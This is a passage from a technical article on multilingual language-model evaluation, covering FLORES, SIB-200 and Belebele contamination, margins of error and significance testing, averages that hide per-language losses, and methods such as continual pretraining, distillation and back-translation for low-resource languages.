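The input does not have to match the training text either. Tan and colleagues had Llama translate the Portuguese FLORES sentences into Vietnamese, then had Bloomz translate the results into Tamil. Llama's Vietnamese overlapped only modestly with the Vietnamese in FLORES (31 BLEU), but Bloomz still scored 79 against the Tamil references. Some inputs that shared almost no wording with the original still produced scores of 20 to 60, though even these inputs often kept the names.

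To see the effect develop, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to translate FLORES sentences between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. BLEU rose by up to 16 points in most directions the model had not trained on, such as Chinese to Tamil, though not into Vietnamese or Swahili. COMET fell in almost every direction. The memorised sentences had raised the overlap with the references, but the other translations had probably got worse.

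### A controlled leak

Models memorise a test efficiently when they are fine-tuned on it. Leaked test sentences might have a much smaller effect in ordinary training, where a few are scattered among billions of others. To find out, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch.

They first searched the training text for sentences from their tests. They treated an example as leaked if the longest continuous match covered more than 70% of the tokens on either side of the translation. About 10% of all examples met this threshold, including 900 of the 3,036 from FLORES, which paired English with Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba. Most of the FLORES matches were probably on the English side, because the English sentences come from public websites and text in the other three languages had been deliberately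 excluded from the training data. If so, around 300 of the 1,012 English devtest sentences were already in a standard collection of training text.

After removing these examples, Kocyigit and colleagues trained a clean model of each size on 325 billion tokens. They then went back to saved versions of each and continued training with test examples mixed in, varying three things:

- whether the model saw the source, the translation or both together
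- whether it saw them early, in the middle, late or throughout
- whether it saw 1, 10 or 100 copies

The main leaked test was WMT 2023, with ten language pairs such as English–German and Hebrew–English. WMT 2024, which was not leaked, was used to check whether the leaked sentences had also made the model a better translator.

Training on the test sentences together with their translations raised BLEU by up to about 9 points in the small model and 30 in the large one. Little of this gain carried over to the clean test, where the improvement was as much as 26 points smaller. The effect was generally larger with more copies and when the copies were spread through training, which is also the most realistic case. When the copies came all at once, the effect partly faded. After 100 early copies, the German-to-English score jumped to around 70 BLEU, but about 100,000 training steps later it had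 fallen to about 40.

Training on the translations without their sources had small and inconsistent effects. This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, who blame memorised target sentences, but the difference probably comes from how those sentences were presented in training. Bloomz was trained to produce the Tamil text in response to a translation request, so a request with a new source language could then trigger it. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the translations as ordinary text, unconnected to any request.

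The most common leak of FLORES is English sentences on the web without their translations. On this evidence, such leaks should raise scores for translation into English only slightly, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The effect of leaked sentence pairs grew with model size, and nobody has run the same experiment on a model as large as the current leaders. Leaked pairs also raised scores more for translation out of English than into it, so they could make the gap between the two directions look smaller than it is.

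For the three languages missing from the training data, even 100 paired copies barely changed the scores. Wolof went from 1.5 to 1.8 BLEU and Yoruba from 1.4 to 1.3. Apparently, a model must have trained on some other text in a language before leaked test sentences can raise its score much. Leaked data is therefore a more likely explanation for a surprisingly good score in Tamil or Swahili than for one in Nuer.

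Neither experiment covered SIB-200 or Belebele. A model that had memorised the English version of a Belebele passage could recognise the Luo version by the names in it and answer the question from the English, but how often this happens is unknown.

### What outsiders can find out

Nobody outside the company can search the training data of a closed model such as GPT or Gemini. FLORES has been public for years, so any recent model could have seen it. It helps if a developer says it removed the test, but removal is difficult because the same sentences appear in many languages. A filter for the English sentences will miss a file that pairs the Tamil and Hindi versions. Even the Bloomz comparison treats Llama as uncontaminated only because nobody has reported contamination.

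Severe memorisation is fairly easy to spot from the output. Two good translators rarely choose the same words, so Tan and colleagues treat a BLEU score of 80 with a COMET score of 0.9 as suspicious, but a BLEU score of 40 with the same COMET score as normal for a good system. A much lower score on comparable new text also suggests memorisation, although the Jinghpaw results show that a model that has not seen the test sentences can also do much better on one kind of text than another.

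Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to text. A model that has seen a test file may assign unusually high probabilities to the file's sentences, or a higher probability to their published order than to a shuffled one. Outsiders can rarely use these methods on closed models because they lack full access to the probabilities.

Tan and colleagues suggest testing whether a model has seen the sentences in training by changing the names in the source. They replaced every name, date and number in the sentences that had any, and Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU. But Llama also lost about 10, because the references still contained the original details and faithful translations no longer matched them. The size of the drop alone is therefore weak evidence that a model saw the sentences in training.

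The translations themselves are better evidence of memorization. In one test sentence, the researchers replaced Raymond Damadian, a pioneer of medical scanning, with Elon Musk. If a model's translation still names Damadian, the model must have recalled the name from memory. This check needs no probabilities or training data, so it also works on closed models. It can catch a model that recites whole sentences, but it cannot rule out a leak that raised the score by two or three points, because the output would look just like a slightly better translator's.

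## What can an average score hide, and which differences are noise?

A gain of two or three points can come from leaked test data or from luck. A model's SIB-200 score could easily change by five points with a different set of 204 test sentences. Averaging over many languages reduces this noise, but less than one might expect, and the average can hide losses in half of those languages.

### The margin of error of one score

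Suppose a model would correctly answer a share *p* of all possible questions of some kind, and a test contains *n* of them. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a single answer has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent answers has a variance *n* times smaller. Its square root is the standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

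About 95% of such tests would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, a distance called the margin of error. Since *p* is unknown, testers use the observed score to estimate the standard error. For a SIB-200 score of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 204), or 3.4 points, so the margin is 6.7 points either way. For a Belebele score of 65%, the margin is 3.1 points.

| Test | Items | Margin at 40% | Margin at 65% | Margin at 90% |
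|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200, test split | 204 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| SIB-200, all sentences | 1,004 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Belebele | 900 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. The AI Language Proficiency Monitor uses ten items per language, so a score of 40% has a margin of about 30 points. Most of the AfroBench models scored between 82% and 90% on SIB-200 in English, and each score has a margin of 4 to 5 points, so their exact order means little.

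Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this formula by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The margin therefore covers only the chance variation from which questions were sampled. It doesn't cover bad translations, a poorly chosen prompt or leaked test data, which can shift a score by more than the margin however many questions there are.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but many of Belebele's questions share a passage. The benchmark has 900 questions on 488 passages, with at most two per passage, so 412 passages have two questions. A model that misreads a passage may get both questions wrong. If the results on paired questions have a correlation of *r*, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.92*r*). At a score of 65%, the margin is 3.8 points if the correlation is 0.5 and 4.3 points if the two results always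 agree.

The true figure is probably near the low end. Miller found that accounting for shared passages increased the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, an English reading test with about three questions per passage. A correlation of about 0.1 between answers on the same passage would produce this increase, and would raise Belebele's margin only to about 3.3. The standard error tripled on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage.

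Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that holds for a given paper, a reported margin of error of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

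Suppose model A scores 65% on Belebele and model B scores 68%, a difference of 27 questions. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores would add, and the margin of error for the difference would be 4.4 points. The 3-point gap would then be within the noise.

But both models answered the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference. If *b* is the number that only B gets right and *a* the number that only A gets right, the standard error of the difference is

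SE = √(*a* + *b* − (*b* − *a*)² / *n*) / *n*

If the models disagree on 117 questions, 72 to 45 in B's favour, the margin of error is 2.3 points, so B's 3-point lead is statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would rarely produce it. If they disagree on 301 questions, 164 to 137, the margin of error is 3.8 points and the lead could be luck. The models' scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the question-by-question results to tell the cases apart. Miller recommends that papers publish the paired difference and its standard error next to the scores.

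A small test can also miss a real improvement. In one of Miller's examples, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the true difference between them must be 13.2 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Averaging ten answers per question lowers this to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, a single run on 900 questions would detect a difference of about 6 points. SIB-200 has only 204 questions, so "no significant difference" on it is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

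Many testers set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that it always gives the same answer. This makes a run repeatable but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of the question scores is 1/4. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance is still 1/4. Averaging many sampled answers to each question would bring it down towards 1/12.

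### Error bars for BLEU

Corpus BLEU has no such simple formula, because it is not an average of separate sentence scores. The usual solution is the bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,012 sentences at random from the devtest results, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate BLEU for this new set.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

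To compare two systems, a tester scores both on the same drawn sentences each time and records the difference.

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, estimated the standard error of scores for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, translating between English and eight well-resourced languages on the FLORES-200 devtest. It averaged 0.5 to 0.6 points of BLEU and 0.4 to 0.5 points of chrF++, which gives a margin of about 1 point for a single score. When they also had each model translate every sentence five times with some randomness and included that variation, the standard error rose to about 0.6–0.8 BLEU.

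Two of the models, Aya Expanse and TowerInstruct, differed significantly on BLEU in only 6 of 16 directions. Sälevä and colleagues treated the two models' errors as independent, so a paired bootstrap would probably have found more significant differences. On the other hand, neighbouring FLORES sentences often come from the same article, and resampling sentences individually ignores any similarity between them. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, can resample whole groups of related items instead.

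A statistically significant difference can still be too small for human raters to notice, and with too few sentences, even a large difference can be indistinguishable from chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found significant differences between systems' BLEU scores when it used 10,000 sentences, but none when it used ten.

### Many languages at once

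A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. Comparing two equally good models in 12 languages therefore carries a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Comparing them in 200 languages would produce about ten false alarms on average.

Holm's correction prevents most of these. It sorts the *p*-values, which measure how easily luck could produce each difference, from smallest to largest. With 12 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a paper reports as real. *evalci* offers both and applies them to every comparison.

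Comparing many models creates the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of several models differ. With only two models, it matches the paired test. An extended version accounts for questions that share a passage.

Averaging over languages seems to offer an escape, because independent errors partly cancel. If the SIB-200 errors in 12 languages were independent, a margin of 6.7 points for one language would shrink to 1.9 for the average. But all 12 languages use the same 204 sentences. If those happen to include many easy ones about football, every language's score goes up. When the errors of any two languages have a correlation of *r*, the margin for an average over *L* languages is

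margin for one language × √((1 + (*L* − 1)*r*) / *L*)

Miller's results for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, suggest a realistic value for *r*. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 answers were treated as independent and 1.62 after allowing for the repeated problems, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With that value, the SIB-200 margin would be 3.9 points for an average over 12 languages and 3.6 for one over 205. Adding languages beyond the first dozen or so therefore broadens coverage but barely improves precision. Comparing two models on the same sentences removes much of the error that the languages share, which is another reason to use paired differences.

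### One average taken apart

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model in one language by changing less than about 1% of its weights. The paper reports every score by language and task, so readers can see the scores behind its averages.

They worked with neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text in each of 12 languages, turned these rates into shares *q* that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy, −Σ *q* log *q*. The entropy is 2.48 for a neuron that is equally active in all 12 languages and 0 for one that is active in a single language. They kept the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, as long as these were also highly active in at least one language.

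Fine-tuning only the weights attached to each language's neurons, on up to 100 million tokens of web text per language, raised the average score over the 12 languages from 29.56 to 33.02. In Llama 3.1 8B, those weights numbered 14 million for Georgian (0.18% of the model) and 74 million for Welsh (0.92%).

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 into English (BLEU) | 28.82 | 31.37 | +2.55 |
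| FLORES-200 out of English (BLEU) | 11.62 | 16.57 | +4.95 |
| OPUS-100 into English (BLEU) | 19.59 | 24.34 | +4.75 |
| OPUS-100 out of English (BLEU) | 13.32 | 17.23 | +3.91 |
| SIB-200 (accuracy) | 40.89 | 44.94 | +4.05 |
| Belebele (accuracy, 11 languages) | 66.52 | 66.84 | +0.32 |
| Published average | 29.56 | 33.02 | +3.46 |

The average counts a point of BLEU the same as a point of accuracy, although the two aren't equivalent. Four of the six scores are BLEU, and they account for about four-fifths of the gain, so the average gives little evidence of whether the model understands these languages better.

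Belebele does not include Welsh. Its scores are by far the highest of the six tests, so leaving it out lowers Welsh's average. Before training, Welsh had the second-lowest average of the 12 languages, but the third-highest on the five tests that all 12 share.

The SIB-200 and Belebele averages also conceal very different results by language:

| Language | Belebele change | SIB-200 change |
|---|---|---|
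| Maltese | +8.8 | +1.0 |
| Icelandic | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Latvian | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| Afrikaans | +1.0 | +8.8 |
| Lithuanian | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Georgian | −0.8 | −5.9 |
| Slovak | −0.8 | +5.9 |
| Estonian | −1.7 | +15.7 |
| Nepali | −2.2 | +21.6 |
| Slovenian | −2.4 | +5.9 |
| Macedonian | −4.4 | −3.9 |
| Welsh | | −1.5 |

On Belebele, scores fell for six of the 11 languages, and without Maltese the average would have fallen by half a point. On SIB-200, Estonian and Nepali account for about three-quarters of the total gain, and the other ten languages gained 1.1 points on average. Lithuanian's rise of 0.5 points amounts to one more sentence classified correctly.

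Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The tables contain only totals, so a reader has to use the wider, unpaired margins, which are about 4.4 points on Belebele and 9.5 on SIB-200. Only Maltese and Macedonian exceed the Belebele margin, and only Estonian and Nepali exceed the SIB-200 margin. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, the change for Macedonian is no longer significant (its *p*-value is about 0.03), but the other three still are. A paired test might find more significant changes.

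Even the large SIB-200 gains may not reflect better understanding. Before training, the model scored 67% on Belebele and 41% on SIB-200, although naming a topic is normally much easier than answering a question about a passage. It may have had trouble with the format of the topic question, and training on more text may have changed how it answered. Estonian and Nepali gained the most on SIB-200 but lost slightly on Belebele. But their translation scores improved, so the training probably taught the model something about both languages.

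The average gain is more convincing than the gains for individual languages. If the 12 languages are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the average gain is 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. However, Gurgurov and colleagues used FLORES text to decide which saved version of each model to keep. SIB-200 and Belebele come from the same sentences, so this choice could slightly raise scores on all three benchmarks.

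### When the comparison model is broken

Gurgurov and colleagues also fine-tuned all of Llama's weights on the same text, and the average fell to 11.88. This model scored 21.2% on Belebele and 11.2% on SIB-200, both below chance. In Georgian, it scored 0.00 on Belebele, almost certainly because its replies contained no usable answer. Its score for translating from Georgian also fell, from 18.9 BLEU to 1.1. The 21-point gap between this model and the one with only selected neurons fine-tuned mostly reflects how badly the full fine-tuning went.

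A fairer comparison is with randomly chosen neurons, using the same number and the same training text. It shows whether picking the right neurons matters or whether any small set would do. Gurgurov and colleagues ran it on three models:

| Model | Before | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Languages where selected neurons did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 11 of 12 |
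| Mistral Nemo 12B | 26.2 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 5 of 12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 25.7 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 9 of 12 |

If both choices were equally good, one of them would win in at least 11 of 12 languages less than 1% of the time, so the selection probably helped Llama. The size of the advantage is less certain. In Latvian, the random version scored 10.8% on SIB-200, again below chance, and that single score accounts for most of the gap between the two versions in that language.

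On Mistral Nemo, the selected neurons have a higher mean than the random ones but scored lower in seven languages. Their lead depends on Icelandic, where the random version's translations into English fell from 22.2 to 5.4 BLEU. Without Icelandic, the random neurons would be slightly ahead. With the selected neurons, the model's Belebele average rose by 1.2 points, but only because Maltese rose by 31 points, and scores fell in seven of the 11 languages.

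With the selected neurons, Aya Expanse improved on Belebele in all 11 languages, by an average of 13.4 points, and on SIB-200 in all 12, by an average of 19.5. But random neurons produced about nine-tenths of the gain in the overall average. The additional text clearly helped this model, though the evidence that careful selection helped is weak. If selected neurons were no better than random ones, they would still win in at least nine of 12 languages about 7% of the time by chance.

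The effect on English scores also differed between models. On six English tests of knowledge and common sense, the average stayed at 63 for Llama but fell by 3.4 points for Mistral Nemo and 1.4 for Aya Expanse.

These tables don't show how much each score varies between repeated training runs. Sälevä and colleagues measured that variation for another task, finding names in text, using ten training runs per model. It was often about as large as the variation from resampling the test data. Because of the two combined, a difference below 3 to 4 points on one dataset was usually not significant.

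### Other ways to summarise the scores

The Belebele results for Llama improve or worsen depending on the summary:

| Summary of the 11 scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Median | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| Languages at 65% or above | 7 | 9 |
| Languages at 70% or above | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 57.7 (Maltese) | 57.4 (Nepali) |
| Mean of the lowest three | 59.0 | 60.4 |

Counting languages above a threshold is useful when the threshold matters, for example because a product needs that accuracy. Otherwise, tiny changes can look like progress or decline. Slovenian fell below 70% by losing 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error, and Estonian would have dropped out of the 65% group with one fewer correct answer.

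A mean can hide a language that a model handles badly, but the lowest score shows it. Here, Maltese had the lowest score and improved by almost nine points, but the lowest score didn't rise because Nepali became the lowest. Chance also affects the lowest score more than the mean. If a model's true SIB-200 accuracy were 40% in each of 200 languages, its lowest score would still be eight or nine points below that by chance. The average of the lowest three scores, or of the lowest tenth, varies less.

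The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, favors models that do about equally well in every language. Sälevä and colleagues compared four models on XQuAD, a question-answering test in 12 languages, and simulated 1,000 repeats of the experiment. Clarus-7B had a higher ordinary mean than Gemma 2 9B in 75.5% of the repeats, but Gemma had a higher geometric mean in 94.9%, because its scores varied less between languages. A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so the 0.00 in Georgian would make it zero across all 11 languages.

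Grouping languages by how much data they have, and separating the translation directions, can reveal losses that a single average would hide. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on parallel sentences used in both directions, its COMET scores changed as follows:

| Direction | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English | +3.1 | +7.0 | +20.7 |
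| Out of Chinese | +4.3 | +7.4 | +20.4 |
| Into English | −2.1 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
| Into Chinese | −11.8 | −12.4 | −7.4 |

The plain average of these 12 changes is a gain of 1.8 points, even though translation into both English and Chinese got worse at every resource level. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the training had worked. An average for a low-resource group that includes both Swahili and Nuer can also hide large differences between languages.

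### Which languages are in the average?

An average also depends on which languages the test includes. Builders of multilingual tests tend to choose languages for which they can find translators, and these languages usually have more text online. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, WMT 2025) estimates how much this inflates models' average scores.

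They took four tests that exist in 7 to 15 languages and used Meta's NLLB translation model to extend them to as many as 198. The tests cover whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), whether two sentences mean the same (PAWS-X), which of two causes or effects is more plausible (XCOPA), and which ending fits a story (XStoryCloze). They then compared the average over the original languages with the average over the larger set, using machine-translated text for both. These are the accuracies for low-resource languages, defined by their share of each model's own training data:

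| Model | Test | Original languages | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | XNLI | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| XLM-R | XCOPA | 66.4 | 61.7 |
| XLM-R | XStoryCloze | 74.1 | 69.9 |
| Bloomz | XNLI (two labels) | 70.9 | 68.3 |
| Bloomz | XCOPA | 63.0 | 54.3 |
| Bloomz | XStoryCloze | 79.4 | 64.5 |
| Aya-101 | XNLI (two labels) | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Aya-101 | XCOPA | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Aya-101 | XStoryCloze | 85.5 | 86.4 |

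Models' average scores were higher with the original selection in seven of the nine comparisons, by 2.5 to 14.9 points. (The paper's text gives 8.7 as the largest difference, but its table shows 14.9.) Aya-101, which was trained on 101 languages, scored lower with the original selection in two of its three comparisons. For high-resource languages, the two averages were mostly similar.

Some of the difference may come from the translations. NLLB translates worse into languages with less data, so the added languages probably have more faulty questions. Rajaee and colleagues checked the machine translations against human ones and found that accuracy differed by only 2.6 points on average. But they could check only languages that already had a human-translated test, which are better served. Even among these, Aya-101 scored 8 points lower on machine-translated stories in Burmese, Basque and Russian.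 The study is good evidence that the choice of languages matters, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

FLORES and SIB-200 cover about 200 languages, so the same bias can arise when a paper reports only some of them. This bias probably helps explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on mSTEB's longer list of African languages than on AfroBench's 14. The 12 languages in the neuron study are better resourced than most FLORES languages. Several have at least hundreds of thousands of speakers and the support of a national education system, and none is in the lowest of Joshi's resource classes. A gain in Maltese or Estonian therefore doesn't reliably predict one in Nuer or Kabiyè.

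## Why are these scores hard to raise?

Most methods for improving a model in a low-resource language raise at least one of the three scores, but few raise all three. More training on the language usually improves translation, but it may not improve comprehension, and it can make the model worse at English or at handling the format of a task.

### Too little text, and too little variety

Training data contains far more text in some languages than in others, even when they have similar numbers of speakers. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data of the multilingual model XGLM had 71 gigabytes of Norwegian and 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, though Quechua has more native speakers. The training data of BLOOM, the base model for Bloomz, had 0.07 megabytes, or perhaps 12,000 words, of Akan, a language with 8 million native speakers.

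Chang and colleagues gathered what text they could find for 350 languages and adjusted the sizes for scripts that need more bytes. Only 166 languages had the equivalent of 100 megabytes of English, or about 20 million tokens, and 83 had the equivalent of a gigabyte. The researchers illustrate the effect of data size with small English models trained on different amounts of text. Given "Goldfish are", the model trained on 5 megabytes continues "a few years of the most of the most of the most", while the one trained on 100 megabytes produces a grammatical sentence that doesn't make much sense.

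Translated text is even more concentrated. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, assembled sentence pairs for 2,507 language combinations. The four largest combinations contain about a fifth of the text, while the 909 smallest, over a third of the list, together contain 0.04%.

The available text also tends to come from a few sources, which limits what it can teach. In *Back-Translation Still Matters* (October 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to translate into Odia from 1,000 sentence pairs and increasing amounts of untranslated text, nearly all from one collection. These are its scores on the learned metric XCOMET, for new sentences from that collection and for FLORES:

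| Untranslated sentences per language | Same collection | FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 30.6 |
| 20,000 | 61.0 | 35.8 |
| 40,000 | 66.3 | 39.0 |
| 80,000 | 67.9 | 38.8 |

The model gained 26 points on text similar to its training data but only 8 on FLORES, and the last 40,000 training sentences did not improve its FLORES score. This problem of weak transfer was worse for the Jinghpaw model trained on folktales.

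### Continual pretraining and forgetting

The most direct method is continual pretraining, in which a finished model is trained further to predict the next token in text in the new languages. Each update changes weights that the model also uses for English, arithmetic and following prompts. The training rewards only good predictions on the new text, so the model can lose earlier skills that the text doesn't exercise, which researchers call forgetting.

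EMMA-500 is the largest test of the method described here. Ji and colleagues continued the training of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, on text in more than 500 languages. One mix had ordinary text in each language plus books, scientific papers, instructions and code, 419 billion tokens in all. The other added translated sentence pairs and came to 671 billion. The project used more than 800,000 hours of processor time. These are averages over all the languages in each test, with chrF++ for FLORES-200 and accuracy for the other two:

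| Model | FLORES out of English | FLORES into English | SIB-200 | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.1 | 43.7 | 63.7 | 40.7 |
| + text | 38.3 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 39.7 |
| + text and translations | 42.2 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.7 | 44.1 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| + text | 37.4 | 48.1 | 26.2 | 38.9 |
| + text and translations | 42.1 | 53.5 | 62.1 | 37.0 |

Translation improved substantially in all four versions, especially out of English, while Belebele accuracy fell in all four. Llama 3's overall drop was small, but its scores in individual languages changed a lot in both directions. With the translation mix, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 35.2% in Northern Sotho and from 35.1% to 39.3% in Mongolian, but fell from 74.6% to 56.8% in English and from 60.2% to 46.0% in Italian. Ji and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable for a model meant for low-resource languages. But the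 Northern Sotho score is still poor, equal to about 14% after correction for guessing.

The SIB-200 results are erratic. Adding translations lowered the score by 21 points in one model and raised it by 36 in the other, though the two started out nearly alike. The worst version scored 26.2%, close to what a model gets by always answering "science/technology", yet its translations had improved in both directions. It is very unlikely to have lost its ability to understand 200 languages while getting better at translating them, so the training more likely disrupted how it picks a label.

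An earlier EMMA-500 model, based on Llama 2, had almost no such losses. Ji and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models are harder to adapt. Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 2 on only 2 trillion. That may be true, but Llama 2's scores also had less room to fall, since its Belebele average before the extra training was 26.3%, barely above chance.

### Interference between languages

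A model uses the same weights for all its languages, so training it on one can make it worse at another. *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* (Li et al., 2025) measured this by training 36 models, one for each combination of three base models, three groups of languages and four data mixes. Each was trained on about 100 million tokens of text, and some were also trained on 50 million tokens of program code. The tests included related languages that were not in the training data.

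After Llama 3.1 trained on translated sentences in one group of languages (Thai, Yoruba, Shona and Wolof), its SIB-200 accuracy rose by a relative 15% in those languages but fell by 28% in related languages such as Lao, Igbo and Bambara. Related languages got worse in all 12 Llama 3.1 runs, but they improved in 11 of the 24 runs with the two weaker base models.

Some of this damage is probably the model forgetting the task rather than the language. In another group, training on ordinary text lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy in related languages such as Hindi and Tagalog by 31%. When the training mix included code, the loss was only 11%. Code teaches a model almost no Tagalog, but it may preserve the ability to continue structured patterns, such as a SIB-200 prompt with three worked examples.

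Translated sentences had opposite effects on the two tests. These are Llama 3.1's results by how much data the languages have:

| Test and languages | Before | Ordinary text | Translated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200, high-resource | 76.6 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| SIB-200, medium-resource | 65.9 | 52.5 | 64.1 |
| SIB-200, low-resource | 56.9 | 52.0 | 62.9 |
| FLORES into English, high-resource (BLEU) | 28.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 |

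When training on translation lowers a model's translation scores, much of the loss may come from the model failing to stop at the end of the translation. Li and colleagues found that the models often translated the sentence and then added the name of another language and more text in that language. BLEU counts the extra words as errors. If 20 unrelated words follow a perfect 20-word translation, its score falls from 100 to about 48.

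The training format probably caused this, because each sentence pair was a line of text with two language labels. EMMA-500 used similar labels but put ten pairs from the same two languages into each document, and its translations improved. It also had several thousand times as much data, so the format may not be the only reason.

### A separate small model for each language

Giving every language its own model rules out interference between languages. Chang and colleagues did this for their 350 languages with the Goldfish models. The largest of these have 125 million parameters and were trained on at most a gigabyte of text, and each has its own tokeniser.

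These models cannot translate, since they know only one language. Chang and colleagues used FLORES to measure prediction instead. They gave a model the first half of each sentence, *s*₁, and calculated how improbable it found the second half, *s*₂:

log-perplexity = average of −log P(*s*₂ | *s*₁)

Goldfish predicted the text better than all four large multilingual models in the comparison (4.5 to 10 billion parameters) on 98 of the 204 FLORES languages. Even a table of how often one token follows another predicted the text better than BLOOM in 20 of 46 languages. A model can therefore be very bad at writing a language listed as supported.

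Goldfish also did well on MultiBLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. It averaged 78.8% (chance is 50%), slightly ahead of much larger models such as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (78.0%). On Belebele, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 28.2%.

Grammar often depends on less context than comprehension does. A model can often choose the right verb ending from the subject a few words earlier, and a few million sentences contain many examples of that pattern. Answering a Belebele question often requires connecting several sentences. The Goldfish models had very little text to learn this from, and they weren't trained to answer questions. The other small models in the comparison did no better, with scores between 22.7% and 29.0%, so the result doesn't mean that single-language training is especially bad for comprehension.

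### Learning from a stronger model

A large model that is already reasonably good at a language can write training text for a smaller one. *Kakugo* (2026) automates this for 54 languages at under $50 each. The teacher model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B, writes questions and tasks in the target language, answers them, and translates existing English instructions. The student model, IBM's Granite 4 Micro with about 3 billion parameters, then trains on 23 to 77 million tokens of this text.

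All the scores rose on average: by 8.8 points on SIB-200, 9.9 on Belebele, and 8.5 and 13.1 chrF++ on FLORES into and out of English. The gains varied greatly by language, as these before-and-after scores show:

| Language | SIB-200 | Belebele | FLORES into English | FLORES out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 26.4 → 51.2 | 30.0 → 36.8 | 18.8 → 31.6 | 1.1 → 8.4 |
| Maori | 49.3 → 68.2 | 31.5 → 35.0 | 27.3 → 38.9 | 11.3 → 36.7 |
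| Swahili | 73.6 → 74.6 | 45.2 → 54.6 | 41.0 → 52.8 | 20.1 → 38.8 |
| Bengali | 85.6 → 85.6 | 64.5 → 65.9 | 53.5 → 51.1 | 37.4 → 36.5 |

The student model was already fairly good at Bengali and gained almost nothing. The method also can't help with languages the teacher model handles poorly. This may be why Chuvash, a language of central Russia, did not improve in either translation direction.

Kakugo probably raised Belebele scores where EMMA-500 did not because of the kind of text it used. Its teacher model wrote many questions about passages of web text, a task similar to Belebele's. When Kakugo trained student models on equal, much smaller amounts of each kind of material, the passage-based tasks raised the Belebele score from 41.8% to 43.1%, while the other kinds lowered it slightly.

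These small experiments also produced a case of forgetting. After the student was trained only on general questions and answers in Bengali, its Bengali-to-English translation score fell from 53.5 to 0.7 chrF++, while its SIB-200 score barely changed (83.1%). The teacher was instructed to answer in Bengali by default, so the student had probably learned to write in Bengali regardless of the language requested.

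One native speaker each of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba compared replies from the old and new models without knowing which was which, and they generally preferred the new ones. This suggests that the gains go beyond the test formats, although all three speakers co-wrote the paper.

### Back-translation

Back-translation uses ordinary text in the low-resource language to improve translation into it. The method is older than language models, and *Back-Translation Still Matters* adapts it to them. To practise English to Odia, the program repeats these steps:

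1. It takes a sentence that a person wrote in Odia.
2. The current model translates the sentence into English, however badly.
3. The model trains to produce the original Odia from its own English version.

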